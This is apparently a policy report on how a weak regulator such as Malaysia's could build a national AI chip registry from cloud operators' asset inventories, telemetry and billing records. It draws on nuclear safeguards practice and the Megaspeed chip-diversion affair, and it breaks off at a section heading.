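# Using Cloud Operators' Asset Records for a National Compute Registry When the Regulator Is Weak

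## What a compute registry is and why a weak regulator would use operators' records

A national compute registry is a government record of the AI chips in a country, which are the specialised processors that train and run AI models. It lists each chip's location, owner, operator and status. A state might want one to enforce export rules, plan its power supply, or know who on its territory could train a large model. Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and in late 2026 its government was still trying to start a registry.

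On 12 November 2026 the minister of investment, trade and industry, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Companies applying to build data centres would have to disclose who runs the site, where it is and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) they are bringing in, as AsiaOne reported in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 1 December he told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He wanted the US to name the importing companies and data centre operators, so that Malaysia could enter them in its own registry and track whether the equipment later left the country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to aid enforcement* (2026).

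The issue had to be addressed because the US tightened its chip export rules in November and was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese users get around the earlier rules. Megaspeed denies this.

### What Malaysian agencies could see

The government knew a fair amount about data centres' buildings and electricity supply. It knew of 117 approved projects, some running and some under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also knew that those projects had secured approval for 12.3 gigawatts of supply by August, and that peak demand was projected to reach 8.39 gigawatts in 2030, according to The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026). Officials also visited data centres where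 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was a tenant. The ministry (MITI) described these visits as routine monitoring of the sector and insisted that they had not cleared anyone, AsiaOne reported in *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026).

Very little of this information is about the chips. An approved power supply is the most that a site may eventually draw. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) puts Malaysia's data centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about a ninth of what the government had approved. People in the industry can only estimate that half of the existing capacity serves the Chinese market, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users.

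Malaysia's legal powers over AI chips have mostly covered chips leaving the country. Importing them requires no permit. Since July 2025, under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a company must get a permit from MITI before it exports, re-exports, tranships or transits high-performance US chips. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) is slightly narrower than the ministry's summary of this rule. It requires 30 days' notice from anyone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips will serve a "restricted activity", which the Act ties to weapons of mass destruction. A later paragraph then requires anyone moving such chips out of or through the country to apply for a permit. On either reading, the directive covers only departures. A smuggler will not apply for a permit, and without a record of the chips that came in, officials have no baseline for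 noticing that some are missing.

The minister, Johari, thought he had even less legal power inside the country. If Speedmatrix had bought GPUs for its own use in data centres, he said on 12 November, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. A day later MITI said it was checking with Customs whether the companies' chips had left the country. By 18 November Reuters was describing Malaysia as investigating the Speedmatrix business, while Johari said he would need the shipping manifests before he could proceed. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, announced a review the next day of whether chips brought into or routed through Malaysia had left again, and whether those shipments were lawful.

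Some of the names the minister wanted were probably in Malaysian government files already, because importers deal with Customs and giving it false information about such goods is a serious offence. His complaint suggests that nobody could retrieve them, perhaps because a server full of GPUs looks much like any other computer on a customs form. If so, the problem was partly missing data and partly data that no one had linked.

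US investigators had better tools for investigating the same company. They opened their case in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June they inspected Megaspeed on site with Singaporean law enforcement, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). The inspection took place about seventeen months before Johari told parliament that he did not know who the importers were.

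### Chips, machines and the companies around them

The Malaysian directive also supplies a workable definition of an AI chip. It borrows the measure in US export rules, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The 2 counts each operation as a multiplication and an addition, and the bit length is the size of the input numbers. A chip that can do 150 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is the directive's main threshold. Chips scoring 1,600 or more are also covered if they have enough performance per square millimetre of silicon, with an exception for those not designed or marketed for data centres. The definition extends to computers and assemblies that contain such chips, which matters because AI chips are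 seldom shipped or used alone. They are installed in servers, often eight to a server, and the servers are mounted in tall cabinets called racks. Nvidia's densest designs put 72 GPUs in one rack.

A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large cloud data centres worldwide, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle. A neocloud is a newer and usually smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. Megaspeed roughly fits this description. Either kind of company may use colocation, where one company owns the building and others own the machines inside it.

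Speedmatrix was a tenant that brought its own servers and chips into Malaysia. Its landlords would know that it rented space and how much power it drew, but the serial numbers would be in Speedmatrix's own records. The disclosure that Johari outlined on 12 November applies to companies planning to build data centres, so it would not cover a tenant moving its own hardware into a finished hall. Unless the law also names tenants, the company that started the argument could stay out of the registry.

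### How nuclear accounting uses operators' books

Nuclear regulators faced a version of this problem half a century ago. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the template for these safeguards agreements. Safeguards under them work in three steps.

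The operator of a reactor or fuel plant records what nuclear material arrives, what leaves and what remains, because only the operator handles it every day.

The state then collects those books and checks them. INFCIRC/153 requires each state to maintain a system of accounting and control for all material under safeguards. The system is divided into "material balance areas", which are zones with separate accounts. It must provide for measuring what enters and leaves, taking a physical inventory, reviewing differences between the sender's and receiver's measurements of a shipment, and making sure that people follow the accounting procedures correctly.

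Finally the IAEA verifies the state's findings, and its verification has to include measurements and observations of its own. The end product is a statement for each area of how much material is unaccounted for over a period, with the limits of accuracy. (The comparison of book inventory with physical inventory that produces such a figure carries over to chips quite well.)

In this system, the first numbers come from the regulated company, and nobody regards that as a scandal. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the state's system and to avoid duplicating its work needlessly. This reliance is acceptable because an outsider whom the operator did not choose can go and measure. The outsider also doesn't have to prove wrongdoing before the IAEA's Board can act. If the IAEA finds that it is "not able to verify" that no diversion took place, the Board may report the matter and take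 further measures, after giving the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. Johari, by contrast, could not proceed in November until someone else produced the manifests. He was right that a minister should not accuse a company without evidence. But under an accounting system, the regulator only asks the company to show where its chips are, and if the company can't, the regulator has a reason to look further without accusing it of anything.

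A state with a weak regulator must still have its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) states that every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must establish a functioning accounting system, even if it has almost no nuclear material. States with so little material can have a lighter regime, with less reporting and fewer inspections, but under the current terms a state that has or plans a nuclear facility cannot. A poorly staffed regulator with a large industry therefore does not qualify. The IAEA offers such regulators help instead, and its strategy for 2012–2017 committed it to providing guidance and training and to supporting states in setting up their accounting systems.

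GPUs are easier to account for than uranium. Each GPU is a separate object with a serial number, so GPUs can in principle be counted exactly, while any measurement of uranium in a processing plant has some error. But chips have no equivalent of the IAEA. The closest equivalent in the Megaspeed affair was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers the export controls. Its agents took part in the June 2025 inspection, but BIS enforces American law for American purposes and has no duty to report to Malaysia.

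Megaspeed, meanwhile, retained an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and independently verify its compliance practices, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census may be accurate, but the company chose who would do the counting, so in the nuclear scheme it counts as a more careful version of the operator's own records.

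### Where the weakness lies

Malaysia's regulator is weak relative to this industry, although the country has a strategic trade law, a permit office and a customs service. The weakness has several parts, and no single remedy would fix them all.

The minister's own statement about importers is enough to show the gap in data. The gap in legal power is nearly as clear, since the law required neither an import permit nor the disclosure of end users. A new law could close the legal gap fairly soon, though the timetable is not firm. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026), a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill should reach the cabinet in 2027, but its stated concerns are energy, water and the benefit to the local digital economy. The chip disclosure requirements might go into that bill or a separate one.

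Technical skill is harder to create by law. The directive requires permit applicants to attach the manufacturer's export classification, so MITI starts from the chip maker's paperwork when deciding whether a chip crosses the threshold. This is sensible because the formula needs peak rates at several bit lengths and sometimes the area of the silicon die, but it also shows how much of the expertise is outside the ministry. The plan to watch power consumption for signs of missing GPUs raises the same worry about expertise. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* objects that the real power draw of chips varies and that the plan lacks physical audits.

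The number of staff at MITI is not known, but their workload is 117 approved projects. The deputy minister's review drew on Customs and other enforcement agencies, which suggests that MITI did not expect to manage the review alone.

A regulator that demands serial numbers from large operators has limited bargaining power, because data centres are Malaysia's biggest source of new capital. By Teoh's figures, they made up 43.9% of all the investment the country approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021. The ministry that would run the registry is also the investment ministry. But the state has some leverage. Operators need its approval for electricity, and since the Megaspeed affair they also need to reassure their banks. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for upcoming projects had stalled, and one said that no lender would deal with a company under US investigation.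 An operator in that position might welcome an official record showing that its chips are where they should be.

Operators' records would help more with the data gap than with the others. A company that rents out AI chips already keeps an asset inventory, a list of its hardware with serial number, location, owner and status, because it has to repair the machines, claim on warranties, insure them and write them off. A ministry could ask for that list long before it had trained people to compile one. The list would also cover chips already in the country, which a new import permit would miss. The buyer list that Johari requested from Washington is a useful second source, but it would show who bought chips, not where they are now, and another government would decide whether to provide it. Singapore's authorities said in November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from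 the US in their own 2025 probe of Megaspeed and other companies.

The records also help a regulator that lacks skilled staff, since reading a well-kept list takes fewer experts than making one. They give the regulator no legal power, however, and may weaken its bargaining position. A ministry that relies on companies' files for its knowledge of the industry will find it awkward to confront those companies, which can lead to regulatory capture. The least reliable files are also likely to come from the operators the state most needs to know about, because a company that has secretly sold chips abroad has a strong reason to leave them on its list.

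Nuclear practice suggests that Malaysia, and any host state in a similar position, can base a credible national registry on operators' records if someone independent is able to count the hardware. In December 2026, Malaysia did not yet have the records and had not decided who would do the counting.

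## Deciding what to count and which operators to cover

A ministry has to decide what it wants to learn before it asks any operator for its asset inventory. Most of what a host state needs to know is how many AI chips are in the country, where they are, who owns them and who uses them. A company that can answer one of these questions often cannot answer another.

| Question | What to record | Who usually knows |
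| --- | --- | --- |
| How many? | Serial number and model of each chip; serial number of its server | Operator |
| Where? | Site, hall and rack; whether the chip is boxed, installed, under repair or gone; dates of arrival and departure | Operator; landlord for the site |
| Whose? | Legal owner and its parent company; any lender with a claim on the chips | Owner and lender |
| Used by whom? | Large customers, their parent companies and the parents' home countries | Operator |

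The customer entries are the hardest to get right. A chip may stay in one rack for years while its users change every week, and the name on a contract may reveal little. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of about US$13.3 billion in computing deals from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears often in the records. But about US$300 million of the deals were between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. A customer entry copied from one of those would name only a sister company, so the table includes parent companies.

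A small agency could ask only about customers who rent a lot of computing power for a month or more. It could also leave customers out of the first version of the registry, but that version would then be of little use for the US rule of November 2026, which depends on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters.

### Chips, servers, racks or computing power

Servers are the easiest thing to count. Companies buy, ship and insure AI hardware by the server, and an inspector can count servers without switching anything off. Criminal cases use the same unit. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges over 917 smuggled servers. But the number of chips depends on the server, so 917 servers contain about 7,300 chips if each holds eight, and half as many if each holds four. A server can also be empty. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming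 company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions schemes in which companies removed the chips from their servers after an inspection.

Racks vary even more, except those the manufacturer sells as complete systems. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced one such rack, with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, from Shanghai back to a customer in Malaysia, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026). Chinese documents indicate that the rack had served as collateral for a loan of about US$14 million.

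Computing power is the most useful unit for policy, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. A regulator can't count it by inspecting a data center, and has to calculate it from a list of chips and a table of their performance ratings.

The best-known figure in the Megaspeed affair, a gap of 50,000 chips, has this problem of units. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued "servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs" at the company's sites. (*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes both passages.) The gap is therefore a difference between two conversions of hardware into GPU counts. It is too large to be a rounding error, but nobody can use it to look for a particular chip.

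A registry should record individual chips, note which server each is in, and calculate computing power from the chip model. Operators would mostly need to export this data from a database, although some may track only servers and would have to use software to read the chips' serial numbers. The ministry would need one skilled employee to maintain a table with hundreds of thousands of rows, and a weak regulator may not have one yet.

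It should also define the chips by TPP and avoid the term "GPU", which the Malaysian minister's disclosure plan used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns computing power equal to about 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, almost 4 million of it in chips Google designed itself. A form that covered only GPUs would miss most of that computing power.

### Working out a threshold

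The US rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, a number that means little until someone converts it into hardware. The peak rates that chip makers advertise already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so a chip's TPP is simply that rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

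12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The rating is consistent with a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published in January, which gives the H200, essentially an H100 with more memory, as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP. Nvidia's brochures also advertise a rate twice as high, for calculations that skip zeros in the data (sparsity). US rules exclude this higher rate, but an official could easily use it by mistake and arrive at 380 chips.

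For a current rack, Epoch AI's smuggling tables imply that one B200, a Blackwell chip, equals about 2.5 H100s:

TPP of one B200 ≈ 2.5 × 15,800 = 39,500

TPP of a 72-chip rack ≈ 72 × 39,500 ≈ 2,840,000

12,000,000 ÷ 2,840,000 ≈ 4.2 racks

So five Blackwell racks in one row would exceed the US threshold. It will take even fewer racks of later chips to exceed it, partly because the rules use whichever bit length gives the highest score and newer chips are very fast on 4-bit numbers. A threshold fixed in TPP therefore covers more small owners as hardware improves, which increases the agency's workload without any change in the law. A threshold based on the number of chips would avoid this, but it would treat weak and strong chips the same.

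Copying the American limit would be a mistake because it applies only to computing power that a data centre supplies to companies based in China and certain other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It also adds up "linked" data centres that work as one. Six linked sites with two Blackwell racks each would exceed the limit together, but a registry that began at 12,000,000 TPP per site would leave out all six, because none would come near that figure alone.

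*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) raises a similar concern about sites of around 5,000 chips, which could jointly carry out a large training run. It recommends tracking chips and their supply chain in preference to searching for buildings. The paper is concerned with governments trying to evade a treaty, which are much tougher opponents than most host states will face. But companies could also split their chips among sites, so the threshold should apply to everything a corporate group holds in the country.

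An earlier US threshold, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was looser. The rule, which the US never enforced, had an exception for small quantities that let exporters send each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, according to Export Compliance Daily. That is about 1,700 H100s.

A small agency might sensibly start with a threshold of 2,500,000 TPP per corporate group, or about 160 H100s. Any group that owned a full Blackwell rack would then have to report it. Epoch AI's case table implies a price of roughly US$25,000 per H100, so the smallest company required to report would own about US$4 million of chips and could afford to do so. A much lower threshold would bring in universities and start-ups, whose forms would take staff time and add few chips.

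Some smuggling will stay below any workable threshold. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. A registry of data centres is poorly suited to catching sales of that size.

### How often to report

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a country's total computing power grew at that pace and no chips were retired, an annual list would be missing 60% of it by the time the next one was due (1 − 1/2.5). A quarterly list would be missing about a fifth.

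More frequent lists take more staff time. If each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects filed quarterly, the ministry would receive 468 returns a year, or about two every working day. With monthly filing, it would receive nearly six a day. Most small agencies would probably do best with quarterly lists and a short notice whenever chips above the threshold arrive, leave or change site.

The notices matter because chips can move quickly. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that the data centre company DayOne cut ties with Speedmatrix after the US blacklisted it. When a data centre drops a tenant, the tenant has to move its machines, and a quarterly list might not show the move for three months.

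### Who reports when several companies are involved

Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, is an example of split control. The developer Crusoe built the data centre with outside investors. Oracle leases it and fills it with Nvidia racks, which OpenAI uses. Such splits are common. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, as Epoch AI notes. If a law told every company to report "its" AI chips, Oracle and OpenAI might both list the same machines, and Crusoe might too. Hyperscalers can also be customers. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent capacity from Nebius, a neocloud, so a ministry that assumed Microsoft owned everything it used would be wrong.

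The simplest rule is that whoever has custody of a chip reports it. Custody means the power to unplug the chip and take it away. In an arrangement like Abilene's, Oracle would report. In ordinary colocation, the tenant would report, and the importer or warehouse would report chips still in their boxes. Some tenants pay the landlord's technicians to do all the physical work, so the law should name the tenant as the default in case each company says the other should report.

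The other companies would have lighter duties. Landlords would list their tenants and the space and power each one rents, so the ministry could notice with little effort when a tenant has filed nothing. The company with custody would name the legal owner and any lender.

Serial numbers let the ministry eliminate the double counting that remains. If two companies report the same serial number, the ministry can count the chip once and find out who holds it. With only totals, nobody can tell whether two companies that each report 20,000 chips are reporting the same ones.

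### Where the chips are and where the risk is

Hyperscalers are the obvious place to start. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They probably also keep the best records, because they have too many chips to manage with a spreadsheet.

Public evidence of smuggling mostly concerns other companies. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends largely on what share of smuggling comes to light, which Epoch AI assumes is between 10% and 80%.

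Other published figures are not fully independent of Epoch AI's estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. This is probably the Epoch AI estimate, which is 466,000 when counted in actual chips rather than H100-equivalents. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives an earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, and Epoch AI based part of its model on that work.

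Two cases account for more than four-fifths of the chips in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion. In the larger one, which involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. According to the indictment, a buyer ordered far more servers than it could store or use. Such a company might never appear in a register of data centre operators, which is another reason to make importers and warehouses report what they hold.

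The other case is Megaspeed, where the official findings are more limited than the press reports. On 23 November the US added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex, to its Entity List, which bars them from receiving American goods without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Alibaba has denied that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. The Departments of Commerce and Justice confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and disclosed that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025, but announced no charges. Singapore's investigation is also still open, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

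The more dramatic details come from journalists and police:

- Nvidia's catalogue of Megaspeed's sites fell about 50,000 GPUs short of the company's imports. Nvidia had earlier said that it found no evidence of diversion, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of these chips went to China.
- US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre, according to a press report that the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) summarised. That is odd for a company that rents out computing power, but those chips were at least in Malaysia.
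- Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary after a request from the FBI and found empty racks and no GPUs, as Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, reported. The hardware may never have been installed there.
- Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). A link between a person and a building does not establish where the chips came from.

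Megaspeed was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with US$4.6 billion of it by 2025, and a Malaysian registry that covered only hyperscalers would have left it out. A ministry can recognize this gap without deciding which of these reports to believe.

### Starting with a few large companies

The ministry still has good reason to cover a few large companies first. Suppose a country has 300,000 AI chips, of which three hyperscalers hold 210,000 and fifteen smaller companies hold the rest. Three returns would then cover 70% of the chips, and the ministry's few inspectors could spend nearly all their time on the fifteen smaller companies. The hyperscalers' chips also carry less risk. A company like Microsoft would endanger a great deal of business by smuggling. There will also be a second record of chips bound for American companies in Malaysia, because the November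 rule exempts those chips from its new licence requirement only if the exporter reports them.

This works only if the large companies hold most of the chips in the country concerned, which a 70% share worldwide does not guarantee. In Malaysia, where people in the industry think half of existing capacity serves the Chinese market, returns from three hyperscalers might have covered only a minority of the chips in 2025. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity there, so the hyperscalers' share is probably rising. But their returns would still omit the chips that other companies have already brought in.

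The inspectors also have to use the time they save to cover other chips. A ministry under pressure to show results could easily publish three clean returns and stop, which would leave it with a good list of only the chips that worried people least.

Ranking companies of every kind by how many chips they have imported would avoid most of this. Customs files and manufacturers' sales records are imperfect sources, particularly when chips pass through distributors and resellers, but the ranking only has to be good enough to put the ten or so largest holders on the first list. In Malaysia, Megaspeed would probably have been near the top.

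## What inventories, telemetry and access logs can prove

Microsoft has millions of servers in more than 300 data centres, according to its *Four pillars of a successful circular datacenter hardware program* (April 2025). Microsoft is the main example here because it has described how it tracks its servers in more detail than Amazon or Oracle has. Its descriptions cover what staff should do but contain very little about how often something goes wrong.

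### One server's life at Microsoft

Suppose Microsoft orders a server with eight AI chips. The first record comes from the factory. Through a Microsoft system called Project Odyssey, suppliers upload a signed list of the security devices attached to the hardware they ship. Each device is a small component whose identity the manufacturer recorded when making the silicon. Factories can check these identities as they assemble components into servers and racks, and Microsoft makes further checks when a rack arrives.

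A server delivery usually has a scheduled time and a ticket (a request in the company's workflow software). The data centre's asset management team checks the server against the ticket and scans it into an inventory tool, according to Microsoft's account of asset management. Staff sign for the server and give it a unique tag. The server is also assigned an owner within the company, who must keep its inventory entry up to date.

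Technicians then install the server and switch it on. The server must prove the identity of its security device before it can run any customer's work, and Microsoft expects it to repeat the proof periodically. These checks should reveal a swapped motherboard. Scheduling software can then assign the server to customers, which creates a record of who had it and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, found that no major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating and billing machines.

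If a part fails, a team called Site Services repairs the server. When Microsoft no longer needs the server, its owner authorises the removal, and the data centre's managers control the removal through another ticket. Hardware travels under lock and tamper-proof seal, and the recipient counts the shipment and confirms by message that it has arrived.

Many retired servers go to one of Microsoft's Circular Centers, where technicians harvest and test parts and use some to repair other servers. Microsoft sells other parts to manufacturers and recycling companies. It reused more than 3.2 million components in its 2024 financial year. Buyers have to document what happens to each batch, and Microsoft uses their reports to calculate the share it has reused or recycled by weight. This is a sensible measure for electronic waste, but it is a poor way to account for GPUs because the total weight would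 barely change if a few went missing. The centres also track components as they sort and ship them, so a ministry should ask for those records instead.

### What Amazon and Oracle disclose

Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps a central inventory that records the owner, location, status and maintenance of its hardware, according to its *Data Center Controls*. These fields are close to what a registry needs. Staff scan items after buying them and track those under repair. But AWS covers all of this in two sentences, and doesn't explain how staff check deliveries or how often anyone compares the inventory with the machines. AWS also keeps the locations of its data centres "strictly confidential", so outsiders can do little to check the inventory themselves.

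Oracle discloses even less about procedure but is clearer about what its inventories must record. Oracle's *Information and Assets Classification* requires each piece of equipment's manufacturer, model, serial number, building, position within the building, and owner within the organisation. Each line of business keeps its own inventory, so a ministry might receive several lists from Oracle, perhaps in different formats.

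Amazon and Microsoft have strict rules for disposing of storage media, to protect customers' data. AWS says that no storage device leaves its data centres until staff have destroyed or wiped it. These rules may not apply to GPUs, because a GPU's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, even though a smuggler would pay far more for a GPU than for a used disk.

### What an asset inventory can prove

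An asset inventory is the best evidence of how many machines an operator has and where they are. Staff mostly update it when a machine is delivered, moved or repaired. If nobody scans the machine then, the record can stay wrong for years. Microsoft's account of asset management does not mention a regular count of the machines already in its halls.

The inventory is weaker evidence of who legally owns the chips. The "owner" listed in an inventory is usually the team responsible for the machine. Oracle's policy, for example, calls for ownership "at the organizational level". The legal owner and any lender are more likely to appear in the finance department's contracts.

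Inventories may also fail to list individual GPUs. Microsoft defines the assets in its data centres as servers and network devices, so a GPU inside a server may have no entry of its own. Replacing a failed GPU would then change which chips are in the country without changing the inventory. Such replacements are uncommon. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 70,000 chips would replace about 315 a year. Unless the repair team's records feed into the registry, it will gradually accumulate the serial numbers of failed chips, and an inspector may take their replacements for unregistered hardware.

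Some machines may be missing from the inventory. In 2024, Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft had over 99% of the physical assets on its production network in a central inventory. By November 2025, Microsoft was centrally tracking more than 98% of its "production infrastructure", which is probably a broader category, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean its records got worse. If 2% of 70,000 chips were untracked, that would be 1,400 chips, or 175 servers with eight chips each. However, the untracked machines may well be old or unusual equipment rather than expensive AI servers.

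A machine's designated owner can edit its entry, and database administrators presumably can too. In a large company, hiding a missing server would take several people, because different teams scan deliveries, approve removals and guard the exits. At a small neocloud, one manager might do all of this. Dividing the work does not help if the company's leaders want the list to be false.

### Telemetry, allocation and billing

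Telemetry is data about machines' identity, condition and use that the operator's software collects automatically. It is most useful alongside two other automatic records, the allocation log and the bill.

| Record | What it contains | How often | Who could falsify it | Registry question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware identity | Proof that a known security device is in the server | At first start, then periodically | The supplier, in the original list | How many? |
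| Utilisation | How busy each chip is, with its power draw and temperature | Every few seconds or minutes | The operator; a customer can distort it by changing its workload | How many are running? |
| Cluster allocation | Which machines each customer had, with start and end times | Whenever a rental or job starts or ends | The operator | Used by whom? |
| Billing | Customer, type of hardware and hours | Per second to per month | The operator; a customer can give a false name | Used by whom? |

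Project Odyssey's identity check verifies a server's security device, so the server might pass even if a GPU is missing. Attestation by the chips and monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence come closer to verifying individual GPUs.

Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer, provides a good example of utilisation data. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month of readings from its 1,792 GPU servers, each with four Nvidia A100s. Software read each chip's counters every 10 seconds, and users could not change that rate. The counters measured how busy the different parts of the chip were, how much memory it used and how much energy it had consumed.

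The readings included the time, the server and the chip, but not the job. To identify the job, the researchers had to match times and servers against the scheduling software's log. A ministry with only utilisation data would therefore know that a chip was busy, but not whose work it was doing. Perlmutter's 7,168 GPUs would also produce far more data than a registry needs, about 62 million readings a day for each counter at one reading every 10 seconds. A monthly summary for each server would be enough.

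Regular readings are good evidence that a chip is switched on somewhere, but they don't prove where. A lack of readings means very little, because the boxed chips that US officials reportedly found in a Malaysian data centre would have produced no telemetry, and neither would chips sold abroad.

### Estimating how much computing a customer used

Allocation logs can also show roughly how much computing each customer did. Avellar and Grunewald give this formula, which follows the approach in *Governing Through the Cloud*:

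Compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The result is a total number of operations. Take a customer that rents 760 H100s, roughly the amount at which the US rule begins to apply, for 30 days. That is 2,592,000 seconds. If the chips average 34% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, then:

989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 2,592,000 × 760 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ operations

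A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. This customer would need more than twelve years to perform that many.

Utilisation is the easiest number to get wrong. In the formula it means the share of peak speed that the chip achieves, but the counter that Nvidia's software labels "GPU utilisation" measures the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, however little work the program did. A chip could show 95% on that counter while working at 34% of its peak speed, and an official who used the counter would overestimate the customer's computing almost threefold. Cankur and colleagues instead multiplied the chip's peak speed by the share of cycles in which its arithmetic units were active. For AI work, the best such counter is for the tensor units, which do most of the matrix multiplication.

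The result also depends on the peak speed used. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the formula gives about 38,000. The paper's figure implies a peak of only about 630 trillion. The ministry should therefore set the peak speed for each chip model itself, in the same table it uses to calculate TPP.

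Some operators will not have measured utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that they estimate it from power consumption, or multiply the hours they billed by an assumed figure. Assuming utilisation of 20% to 50% gives between 3.9 × 10²³ and 9.7 × 10²³ operations for the customer in the example. At 100% the total is about 1.9 × 10²⁴, the most that any job on those chips could have used in the billed hours. This ceiling is the most reliable estimate because it depends only on the hardware and the billed hours, which customers can hardly alter.

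Customers may also declare how much computing they used. An honest declaration can be well below the operator's estimate because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and the customer may not count the repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run declared at 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A gap of that size justifies only a question to the customer.

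### Purposes and end users

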